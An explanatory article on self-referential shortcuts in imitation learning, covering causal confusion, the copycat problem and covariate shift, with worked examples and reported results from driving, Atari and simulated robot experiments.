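# Self-referential shortcuts: when learned policies act on their own body, past actions or past text

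## What it means for a policy to act on itself

A self-referential shortcut is a fault in which a machine-learned system, such as a robot arm, self-driving car or language model, relies on information about itself and neglects information about its task. The information about itself might be where its gripper is, how fast it is moving, what it did a moment ago or what it has already written. In training, this information can predict the right next action so well that the system comes to depend on it. The fault doesn't show until the information stops predicting the right action. A robot may then continue a movement that suits its own posture even though the object has moved.

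*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem underlying this fault to Pomerleau's 1989 work on neural-network driving. It also collects later reports of driving systems that come to rely on their own last steering or braking command.

### Policies and self inputs

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does next. For example, most drivers follow the policy "stop on red, go on green". Here, "policy" always means a learned policy, usually a neural network whose internal numbers, or parameters, are learned in training.

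The most direct way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task, a computer records what there was to see and what the expert did at each moment, and ordinary supervised learning fits the policy to those pairs. It is like learning to cook by watching a hundred dinners being made without ever touching a pan. In the notation of Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

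(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ)),

where the sum runs over M recorded pairs of a situation s and an expert action a, f(s, θ) is the policy's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as that output departs from what the expert did. Nothing in this average concerns the expert's reasons. Any part of the input that predicts the action will lower the penalty, whether or not the expert paid attention to it.

A language model choosing its next words is a policy in the same sense. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the text with that token appended as the new situation. This makes standard language-model pretraining a special case of behaviour cloning.

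A self input is any part of a policy's input that reports on the agent itself. A speedometer gives a human driver one. Self inputs come in three kinds:

- **Body.** A robot's readings of its own joint angles, gripper position and gripper opening go by the name of proprioceptive state. A vehicle's own velocity, acceleration and turning rate are its ego status.
- **Past actions.** The policy may receive its last command, or a longer history of commands.
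- **Past text.** A language model reads back everything it has written since the prompt.

Removing the input that explicitly gives a policy its body state or past actions does not always remove the information. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that a driving policy can recover its previous action from the last two video frames, because the change between them shows what the car just did. A robot's camera can reveal the state of its body in a similar way. *Cloak* (2026), a method for transferring a policy to a different robot hand, computes the hand's outline in the wrist camera's image from the joint readings, the robot's known shape and the camera's position. Because the outline depends on the joints, it gives a network some information about them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive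 States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed the body readings from their robot policies, but they warn that when a two-armed robot works with one arm, a changed view of the idle arm can occasionally make that arm move.

### Shortcuts, and a car that never moves

The word "shortcut" comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them labels them correctly in pastures but misses them on beaches.

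"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes could appear in any corner. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, number of white pixels, and location. No test that keeps the original layout can distinguish them. A self-referential shortcut has the same structure, but the policy relies on its own body, past actions or past text instead of location.

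Wen and colleagues give the standard illustration, a car at a traffic light. The step counts here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An expert brakes at a red light for 50 steps, then accelerates for 50 steps after it turns green. A rule that ignores the road and repeats the previous action makes 99 predictions, since step 1 has no previous action. It is wrong only on step 51, when the expert starts to accelerate, so it scores 98 out of 99, or 99.0%. A rule that looks at the light gets all 99 right. The two scores differ by one prediction, although the first rule is useless for driving and the second is competent.

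The copying rule is useless for driving. If the car is at rest and its last action was "brake", the rule brakes again at every step, so the car never moves, even after the light turns green. Sampling the same scene ten times as often doesn't change this behavior, but it raises the rule's score to 998 correct out of 999, or 99.9%.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back some recordings and score the policy on those. It fails here because the held-out recordings show the same expert waiting at other lights, and the copying rule scores about 99% on them too. The rule gets step 51 wrong, but at step 52 its input contains the *expert's* action from step 51, "accelerate", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. When the rule drives the car, its input at step 52 contains its own wrong action from step 51, and it copies that.

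Someone who already suspected copying could score step 51 alone, where the copying rule gets zero. This test doesn't work when the self input and the task agree on every recorded step. For example, if every demonstration used the same table height, the gripper's height and its distance from the table always differ by the same constant, so nobody can tell from such recordings, however many there are, which of the two a policy is using.

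This is why researchers distinguish open-loop evaluation, which scores a policy's predictions on recorded data, from closed-loop evaluation, which lets the policy act and meet the consequences. In driving, the two agree poorly. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove in a simulator, and they proposed better error measures. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested two of those measures on 82 model variants over longer and busier simulated routes. The measures' correlations with an overall driving score were 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. These figures reflect every way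 a recorded score can mislead, and reliance on self inputs is only one of them.

### How an error comes back as evidence

A policy's action changes its next input, whereas a photo classifier that mislabels a cow has no effect on the next photograph. Self inputs differ in this way from background cues such as grass. Spencer and colleagues distinguish two routes for this effect. In the indirect route, the action changes the world, as when braking changes where the car is and what its camera sees. In the direct route, the previous action is itself an input. A learner that brakes by mistake then receives "brake" as part of its next input, and brakes again.

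Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. A person who learned to drive in a dry summer meets it on the first icy road. There the weather causes the shift, but a policy can also cause it on its own. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) extends the warning to any sequential prediction task in which the learner's input includes some function of its own earlier predictions, a description that covers text generation.

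In the traffic light example, the meaning of an input depends on what produced it. In the recording, the previous action is "brake" at 50 steps (2 to 51), and the light is red at 49 of them. A previous "brake" therefore indicates a red light 98% of the time, because the expert looked at the light before braking. When the copying rule produces the "brake", the input is identical but gives no evidence about the light, because the rule's output doesn't depend on the light.

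*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of this problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, without ever seeing where the prize was beforehand. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly assigns a probability of 1 that the prize is there. When the model itself picks box 1 at random, having no information, the same calculation again gives a probability of 1, although the correct probability is ½.

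Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their fix is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which is imposed from outside and so gives no evidence about what came before it. In symbols, P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½. They add that this makes no difference when the model can see what the expert saw. For example, a policy that has already seen the traffic light learns nothing more about it from its own last action.

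Spencer and colleagues restate a known result that, in the worst case, the total error of a cloned policy that errs at a rate ε per step can grow as T²ε over T steps, since one early mistake may spoil every step after it. If an expert can supply corrections in the situations the learner gets into, the total grows only as Tε. For the copying rule, ε is about 0.01 and T is 100. Without the feedback loop, one would expect about one wrong action. The car makes 50, one at every step after the light changes. The worst-case figure is about 100, which would mean an error at every step.

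### Is it confusion about causes?

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the fault its best-known name. Causal confusion, or causal misidentification, is a policy's mistaking something correlated with the expert's action for the cause of it. Their example is a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the lamp is on. A second policy with the same design, and with the dashboard masked out of its picture, learns to brake for pedestrians. Both fit the recordings well, and only the masked one drives well. De Haan and colleagues take this pattern, in which more information leads to worse behaviour, as the giveaway symptom, and they back it with a formal causal graph and tests on games and simple control tasks.

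Spencer and colleagues dispute the label. They argue that the learner in those experiments can observe every relevant variable, so behaviour cloning would find the right rule given a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited model, which leaves a small error concentrated where feedback magnifies it. They accept that a policy would do badly even with unlimited data if a cause were hidden from it.

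The disagreement depends on whether the policy can see what the expert acted on. In the traffic light example, the light is in the picture, and each further recording adds one more step on which copying fails, so enough data could in principle teach the right rule. More varied demonstrations may therefore fix this kind of case. In the box game, the policy cannot see what the expert acted on, so more recordings of the same kind would not help. That kind of case needs a new sensor or a different way of handling the policy's own actions.

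### When a policy should use its own state

Many tasks require self inputs. Someone adding 7, 5 and 9 aloud needs the running total of 12 to reach 21, and so does a language model that works through the sum in writing. A robot needs its joint angles because the same command has different effects in different postures. For example, turning the shoulder by one degree moves a hand 80 cm from the joint by about 1.4 cm, and a hand 40 cm away by half that. Spencer and colleagues warn about feedback, but they also say that dependence on past actions is often essential for smooth control.

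*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much body readings help a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that outputs movements and is built on a pretrained vision and language model. The tests took place in simulated kitchens and varied only how the model received its body readings. Without them, it succeeded in 54.6% of trials on 45 single-stage tasks. Each of five ways of adding the current reading raised that rate, by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points, but only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from statistical noise.

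A short history of body readings helped more. On 20 multi-stage tasks, feeding the last eight readings to the part of the model that generates movements raised success from 28.2% to 39.0%. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about how the body had been moving. Much longer histories made control worse, especially on knobs and switches. Most of these figures come from a single training run each. The multi-stage trials also used the same types of task as the training data, so the link between body and task stayed intact. The trials show that body readings are useful, but they didn't test what happens when that link breaks.

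So reliance on a self input is a shortcut only if the input stands in for information about the task and the policy fails when the two no longer match. Using the running total is not a shortcut, even though a wrong total will spoil the next one, because the total is part of the task and stands in for nothing else. The copying rule is a shortcut because "brake" was standing in for the colour of the light.

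The same body reading can be legitimate information for one decision and a shortcut for another. A policy can properly use gripper height to decide how far to lower the hand, but using it to infer where the table is would be a shortcut. *Recovering the View* (2026) studies a robot that must move its camera when something blocks the view. A cloned policy can tie those camera movements to the robot's posture in the demonstrations and ignore whether anything is blocking the view. The paper's remedy is to blank out the body readings at random during training, so that the policy must also learn from the image, and to supply them in full at deployment.

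## Atari and driving policies shown their own last action

The idea that a cloned policy can mistake an effect for a cause comes from de Haan and colleagues, who used the example of a dashboard lamp that lights when the driver brakes. As an invented example, suppose a driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road. In 1,000 frames of video this happens ten times, for ten frames each time, and the lamp follows the pedal one frame late. A policy that brakes whenever the lamp is lit agrees with the driver in 980 of the 1,000 frames, because it misses the first frame of each stop and brakes for one extra frame at the end. When this policy drives the car, it never brakes, because only its own braking can light the lamp.

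### Setting the lamp by hand

De Haan and colleagues describe this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Some parts of the policy's present input, such as the pedestrian, cause the expert's action, and they call the remaining parts, such as the lamp, nuisance variables. The previous input and previous action together have arrows to every part of the present input, because a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is usually still there, and pressing the pedal a moment ago lit the lamp. This shared cause, which statisticians call a confounder, makes the lamp and the driver's present braking correlated in the recordings, although the lamp has no influence on the driver.

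Ordinary supervised learning estimates p(action | input), how often the expert took an action when the input happened to have a certain value. De Haan and colleagues want p(action | do(input)), where "do", as in the box game, means that somebody has set the value from outside. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into the input. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes this quantity as what the expert would do if we put them into that state.

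In the example, the lamp is lit in 100 frames and the driver is braking in 90 of them, so p(brake | lamp on) is 0.9. If a mechanic connects the lamp to a random switch, the driver still brakes in one frame out of ten, whether or not the lamp is lit, so p(brake | do(lamp on)) and p(brake | do(lamp off)) are both 0.1.

When a cloned policy drives, the expert's foot no longer controls the lamp, so the lamp's old correlation with pedestrians breaks down, much as it does with the mechanic's switch. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy that is correct on every such "do" question will still work after any change of this kind. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can be correct on all of them only if it relies on the true causes and nothing else.

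### Five tasks, with and without the last action

To test whether extra information does harm, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. The other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown.

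For each task, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), recorded it, and trained two clones to imitate it, using the same recordings and network design. One clone's input included the previous action, as extra numbers among the readings in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small white digit on the screen in the Atari games. The other clone saw random noise in place of the extra numbers, or the screen without the digit.

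Every clone reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. When the clones played, those not shown the last action came closer to the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the clone shown the last action had the lower loss on held-out recordings but earned less reward in play.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a similar problem with Pong's ordinary screen, without an artificially added digit. A policy cloned from the full screen played poorly whether the score display was visible or covered. A policy trained with the display covered played well in both cases.

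### The driving figures

For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues used results already published by other researchers. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. The policy saw a camera image and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also included a trail of the car's own past positions, which is a self input because it shows how the car has been moving.

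Wang and colleagues then had each policy drive ten times in each of eight places it had not seen in training. The game's own driver took over whenever the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds.

| Top of the plan | Trail of past positions | Loss on held-out recordings | Distance between takeovers | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
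| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

With the trail, the policy was better at predicting the expert but drove worse. Wang and colleagues call the loss "perplexity", and lower values are better. They give no unit for the distance.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the first two rows as strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. Those rows alone would be slightly weak evidence, since the collision counts vary a great deal (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). The two north-up rows show the same reversal, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The reversal also appeared even though Wang and colleagues had taken the common precaution of disturbing the expert's driving with random noise every 30 seconds during data collection, so that the recordings would include recoveries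 from error.

The figures don't show why the trail made the driving worse. Wang and colleagues attribute it to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data, but they did not check what the policy was taking from the trail. Extra input can also hurt in a more ordinary way. Adding a road map to the plan made the driving worse too, but it also slightly worsened the loss on held-out recordings, so in that case the loss correctly indicated worse driving.

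### Hiding inputs and searching for the right ones

An obvious fix for a policy that relies on the wrong input is to hide that input, but the difficulty is identifying it. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each of MountainCar's three inputs revealed about the expert's next action. The two real causes, the car's position and velocity, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with that action. The previous action shared 0.654 bits, so it looked more useful than position.

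A standard statistical test for causes checks whether an input gives any further information about the action once the past is known. Here all three inputs scored close to zero (0.013 to 0.027 bits), because the past position, velocity and action determine the present ones. The test would have found no cause for the expert's action, so De Haan and colleagues decided that the learner has to try things out.

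Their two-stage method treats every possible causal graph as a mask that marks each input as kept or hidden. With n inputs there are 2^n masks, so MountainCar, which has three inputs, has eight. The correct mask keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action.

The first stage trains a single network on the demonstrations while repeatedly drawing new random masks. Each mask sets the inputs it hides to zero, and the network also receives the mask so that it can distinguish a hidden input from a real reading of zero. The trained network contains 2^n policies, one for each possible mask of the n inputs.

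The second stage looks for the best mask in one of two ways. If the task provides a reward, the program picks a mask, plays one episode with it and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear regression that predicts reward from the mask, which gives every input a weight. It then favours masks that keep the inputs with high weights. The regression makes the search manageable when there are many possible masks. Hopper's 14 inputs allow 16,384 masks, but the regression estimates only 14 weights and a constant.

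The other way is to run the masked policies, find the situations where they disagree most, and ask the expert what it would do there. A lit lamp and an empty road would be a good choice, since policies that rely on the lamp would brake and the others would drive on. The program then gives more weight to masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

A single pixel in an image is neither a cause nor a nuisance, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network trained to compress each image into a short list of numbers, each ideally with a separate meaning. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Even with 30 numbers, there are about a billion possible masks, or choices of which numbers to keep.

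### How well the masks work

Guided by reward, the search found the correct mask in both MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and the policies performed nearly as well as clones that had never seen the previous action. In the Atari games, the search also improved on the confused clones, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched clones trained on compressed images without the digit. To check the mask chosen for Pong, de Haan and colleagues randomised everything it hid and redrew the frames. The printed digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

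They compared the method with dropout, which here meant training the policy under random masks but showing it every input when it acted. Dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though clearly less than the search did, and among the three games it helped only in UpNDown. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing a mask.

De Haan and colleagues also compared the mask search with DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each resulting situation, and retrains on the answers. For the same number of questions, the mask search earned more reward in both MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach a similar level in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. This would make sense if the fault lies in one bad input, because a few well-chosen questions can identify it, whereas DAgger has to correct the policy's behaviour situation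 by situation. Questioning the expert failed in the Atari games, however, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is a poor stand-in for reward there.

The method also depends on inputs that separate cleanly. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the reward search, and from −140 to −165 with expert questions (closer to zero is better). In the games, the compression itself reduced performance somewhat.

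*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* shows how serious this can be at a larger scale, across 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Plain cloning had a median score of 44.1%. De Haan and colleagues' method scored 36.2% without its search stage, and adding the search helped only slightly. The paper's own method reached 51.2%. It groups similar-looking parts of the picture, such as all the carrots in the game Gopher, and hides whole groups at random during training, without identifying which group is the nuisance.

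*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask search to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table, always in the same places. When Chen and colleagues removed them, an ordinary cloned policy's success rate dropped from 89% to 23%. A policy with a mask chosen by reward succeeded 82% of the time without the extra cubes. A random mask reached 48%, so training under masks accounts for a good part of the gain and the search accounts for the rest.

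Chen and colleagues applied the masks directly to the output of a standard image network, and they offer a proof that the inputs need not separate cleanly. They acknowledge that this output, with 153,600 numbers, is far too large to search thoroughly. A more basic limitation for self-referential shortcuts is that the masks cover only what the camera sees, and the robot's joint positions go into the policy unmasked. The result is good evidence about stray objects on a table, but it doesn't show that the method can stop a robot from relying on its own posture.

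### The case against a causal explanation

Spencer and colleagues base their objection on the definition that an input and an action are unconfounded exactly when p(action | do(input)) equals p(action | input). They argue that these probabilities are equal when nothing is hidden from the policy, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

In the brake lamp example, the lamp alone gives two different answers, 0.9 and 0.1, but the policy also sees the road. Ten of the 1,000 frames show a lit lamp and an empty road, and the driver brakes in none of them. Another ten show a pedestrian and an unlit lamp, and the driver brakes in all of them. These 20 frames already contain the right answers to the "do" questions. On this view, a policy that still follows the lamp was trained on too few such frames, or its network can't fit them.

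This argument depends on those 20 frames. If the lamp lit up in the same frame as the pedal went down, the recordings would never show a lit lamp with an empty road, and more recordings wouldn't help, as with the single table height. The driver would still do something in the missing situations, but the recordings don't show what. The causal description is most useful in these cases because it identifies the missing experiment.

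Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated earlier experiments with better training and different networks. In MountainCar, where their expert scored −99.6, the clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, so the extra input did no harm. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, although results varied widely between runs. Their published comparison of clones with and without the previous action leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, so it covers only part of the original evidence.

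In place of the causal account they offer three regimes of covariate shift, which differ in what the learner can represent and where the expert has been:

- In the **easy** regime, the learner's network is able to represent the expert's rule exactly. Enough data will bring its error down to zero, and plain cloning works.
- In the **Goldilocks** regime, the network can't quite represent the rule, so some error remains, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation the learner will get into.
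- In the **hard** regime, the network can't represent the rule and the learner also reaches situations that the expert never visited.

The new idea is the Goldilocks regime, in which the learner meets no situation more than C times as often as the expert did. The learner then takes at most CTε wrong actions over T steps, where ε is the error rate on the recordings. For example, if a cloned car spends 20% of its time standing at a green light, the expert spends 1% of its time there, and no situation has a higher ratio, then C is 20. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20 wrong actions, compared with 100 in the general worst case and 1 in the ideal case.

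Spencer and colleagues show how a simulator can bring the total back to the ideal. The program runs the learner in simulation to see where it goes, gives more weight to recorded examples from the situations it visits too often, retrains it and repeats. In the example, each recorded frame at a green light would count 20 times. No expert has to answer questions. They prove that this works if the program can estimate the weights well. They could not demonstrate it on the standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did so well on them that there was little left to improve.

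The two accounts lead to different expectations about what will fix a faulty policy:

| What the researcher adds | If the fault is a mistaken cause | If the fault is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| More recordings | They help only if they show the cause and the nuisance coming apart | They are enough in the easy regime |
| A simulator, or a chance to act | A few trials with different masks reveal the true causes | It is enough in the Goldilocks regime |
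| Answers from the expert | A few are enough to choose between masks | The hard regime requires them, in the situations the learner reaches |

De Haan and colleagues' results support both the covariate-shift and the causal explanations. Some of their confused clones did catch up when given more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. They also tested GAIL, a method that lets the learner act and rewards it for behaviour that resembles the expert's. Adding the previous action to GAIL's input made no significant difference to its performance. Since GAIL uses no causal graph or masks, practice in the learner's own situations was apparently enough to prevent the fault. But in Hopper, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what the mask search achieved in tens of episodes. Covariate shift seems to explain better why these clones failed, but the causal account led to a repair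 that needed far fewer episodes.

### When the expert knows something the policy can't see

Hidden causes, as in the box game, create a different problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down for invisible ice because they have heard the weather forecast. A self-driving car trained on recordings of them doesn't have the forecast, so it may learn that fast driving means there is no ice, and then treat its own speed as proof that the road is safe.

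This is the self-delusion from the box game. Vuorio and colleagues also give a small gambling problem in which the clone's own choice can outweigh the evidence against it. One of five slot machines pays out three times in four, and the others pay out one time in four. The expert is told which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The clone isn't told, so its first choice is random. It might, for example, pick machine 1 and win nothing.

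A clone that treats this choice as the expert's will count both the choice and the loss as evidence. If machine 1 is the good one, the chance that an expert would choose it and lose is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If any particular other machine is the good one, the chance that an expert would choose machine 1 and lose is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 1 is the good one therefore rises from 20% to 33%, even though it has just lost. If the clone counts only the loss, the probability correctly falls to about 8%.

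*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, which shares two authors with Spencer and colleagues' paper, studies a similar problem over 2,000 steps. Under some settings, the clone repeated its first random choice for the whole run and so was right only one time in five. A slight change in the noise in the results or the expert's error rate could turn success into failure.

The same paper tests a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The expert could see a target speed, but the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloning did worse with the last five steps of history than without them, even though that history lets the learner narrow down the target. DAgger suffered no sharp drop. Masking the history is a poor remedy in such cases because the policy needs it to work out what the expert knew.

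Vuorio and colleagues propose a way to keep the history. The learner first explores on its own, and a second network learns to infer the hidden factor from how the world responds. That network then estimates the hidden factor in the expert's recordings, and the policy learns to act on the estimate. The method requires exploration but no further help from the expert, and it assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout a run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) drops that assumption in a more general theory.

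Vuorio and colleagues, who include de Haan, also come close to settling the argument over names. They describe the 2019 experiments as a case where the policy observes everything, separate from the problem of hidden causes. They add that Spencer and colleagues discuss the same problem under a different name.

Researchers still disagree about how much can be fixed with recordings alone. Wen and colleagues, who regard copying the previous action as the most common form of causal confusion, try to prevent it without letting the learner practise. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* argues that practice is necessary to rule out such copying, and that good results in simulation may not carry over to real problems.

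## Simulated robots that repeat their previous movement

De Haan and colleagues produced causal confusion by adding the last action to the policy's input. Wen and colleagues found the same fault in simulated robots whose input was only two successive readings of their joints. In what they call the copycat problem, the policy predicts its next action by repeating the previous one.

They expect copycat behaviour when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. A robot leg that swings forward over dozens of small time steps meets both conditions if the policy sees at least two readings. A chess program trained on a master's games meets only the second. Two board positions reveal the last move, but repeating it would almost never match the master's next move.

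### Predicting each action from the nine before it

Wen and colleagues used six standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are the robots from the earlier experiments. Ant and Humanoid are two more legged robots that must walk or run as fast as they can, and Reacher is an arm that must reach a randomly placed target. As in de Haan and colleagues' tests, the clones learned from recordings of an expert trained by reinforcement learning. The expert had full information, but the clones saw only joint positions, not velocities or outside forces.

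One reading of the joints gives the robot's posture but doesn't show whether a leg is swinging forwards or backwards. Two readings show both. In five of the six tasks, clones given two readings scored higher than clones given one. But the change between two readings also reveals the last action, which a clone can learn to repeat as a shortcut.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions and nothing else. They did this for the expert and again for the clone acting on its own. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 8.60 thousandths for the expert and 1.07 thousandths for the clone. The action predictability ratio compares the two errors:

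ratio = (error in predicting the expert's actions) / (error in predicting the policy's actions) = 8.60 / 1.07 ≈ 8.0

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable from its past actions than the expert's are, which suggests copying. Wen and colleagues report the logarithm of this ratio, so 0 means the policy and the expert are equally predictable. Hopper's 8.0 becomes about 2.1 in natural logarithms. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain ratio. The figures below are also plain ratios.

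The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For five of them, the errors and the clone's share of the expert's reward were:

| Task | Expert's error | Clone's error | Ratio | Clone's reward as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Hopper | 0.00860 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
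| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | (rewards are negative) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

More predictable clones received lower rewards. This is only modest evidence that copying caused the low rewards, because the tasks differ in other ways and Humanoid is hard for every imitator. The ratio also measures predictability in general, and a robot is easy to predict if it has fallen over and lies still, or if it makes smaller movements.

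The robots' failures make it more plausible that they were copying their previous movements. One Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving from rest, like the car that stays stopped when the light turns green.

### Removing only the surplus

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the policy's internal representation. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns the two joint readings into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the last action from the same numbers, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

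The obvious version of this, removing everything about the last action, does harm in the traffic light example, which has 50 steps of braking and 50 of accelerating. Suppose the encoder passes on only the colour of the light, which is all the policy needs. An adversary can still recover the last action at 98 of the 99 steps that have one, by predicting "brake" for red and "accelerate" for green. Training the encoder to defeat this adversary would therefore push it to discard the colour of the light.

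Wen and colleagues solve this with a target-conditioned adversary, which receives the expert's next action as an extra input. The adversary can predict the last action correctly at 98 of 99 steps from the next action alone. The colour of the light does not improve its predictions, so the encoder is not penalised for keeping it. If the encoder passes on the last action, the adversary can also get the remaining step right, which is step 51, where the expert's action changes. The encoder is therefore penalised only for information about the last action that the next action does not already provide.

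In symbols, the simple adversary trains the encoder to maximise H(last action | representation), where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the last action. The target-conditioned version maximises H(last action | representation, next action). The complete training objective is

prediction error + λ × (information passed to the decoder) − α × (adversary's error),

with λ set to 0.001 and α to 2. The encoder and decoder learn to make this total small, and the adversary learns to make it large. The middle term is an information bottleneck. It adds noise to the representation and charges for every bit that gets through, which discourages the encoder from passing on anything superfluous.

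Measurements in Hopper confirm that the target-conditioned adversary removed information about the last action as intended. A fresh network given the plain clone's representation and the next action could recover the last action with an error of 0.38 thousandths. With the target-conditioned adversary, the error was 5.97, about the same as the 5.00 obtained from the next action alone. The simple adversary, which removes all information about the last action, also removed useful information, as expected. The error in predicting the next action was 14.62 thousandths with the simple adversary and 9.48 with the target-conditioned one. The plain clone had by far the lowest error, 0.89, but it earned less reward than either.

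The average rewards in the six tasks were:

| Task | Clone, one reading | Clone, two readings | Two readings with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The remedy also made the clones less predictable. In Hopper, the ratio fell from 8.0 to 3.8. This is better evidence than the comparison across tasks, because the task stays the same while predictability falls and reward rises. A reduction in ordinary overfitting can't explain the improvement, since the remedy slightly raised the error on held-out recordings in every task.

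The information bottleneck alone, without the adversary, raised HalfCheetah's reward to 1,260 and Ant's to 2,030, so limiting what the policy can use seems to help in general. Even with the remedy, Humanoid earned about 14% of the expert's reward, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the policy works from images.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, found that the adversary did worse than plain cloning on images. Their method trains a separate network that uses the image history to predict the difference between the next action and the last one. Repeating the last action doesn't help with this task, because it always predicts a difference of zero. The policy then combines this network's internal features with the current image. In a driving simulator with dense traffic,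 successful drives rose from 34.1 to 52.0.

Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They replaced every past image with the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. The policy trained with plain behavioral cloning stopped in 40.88% of the cases where it had been driving on, compared with 16.18% for the policy trained with their method.

### Policies less predictable than the expert

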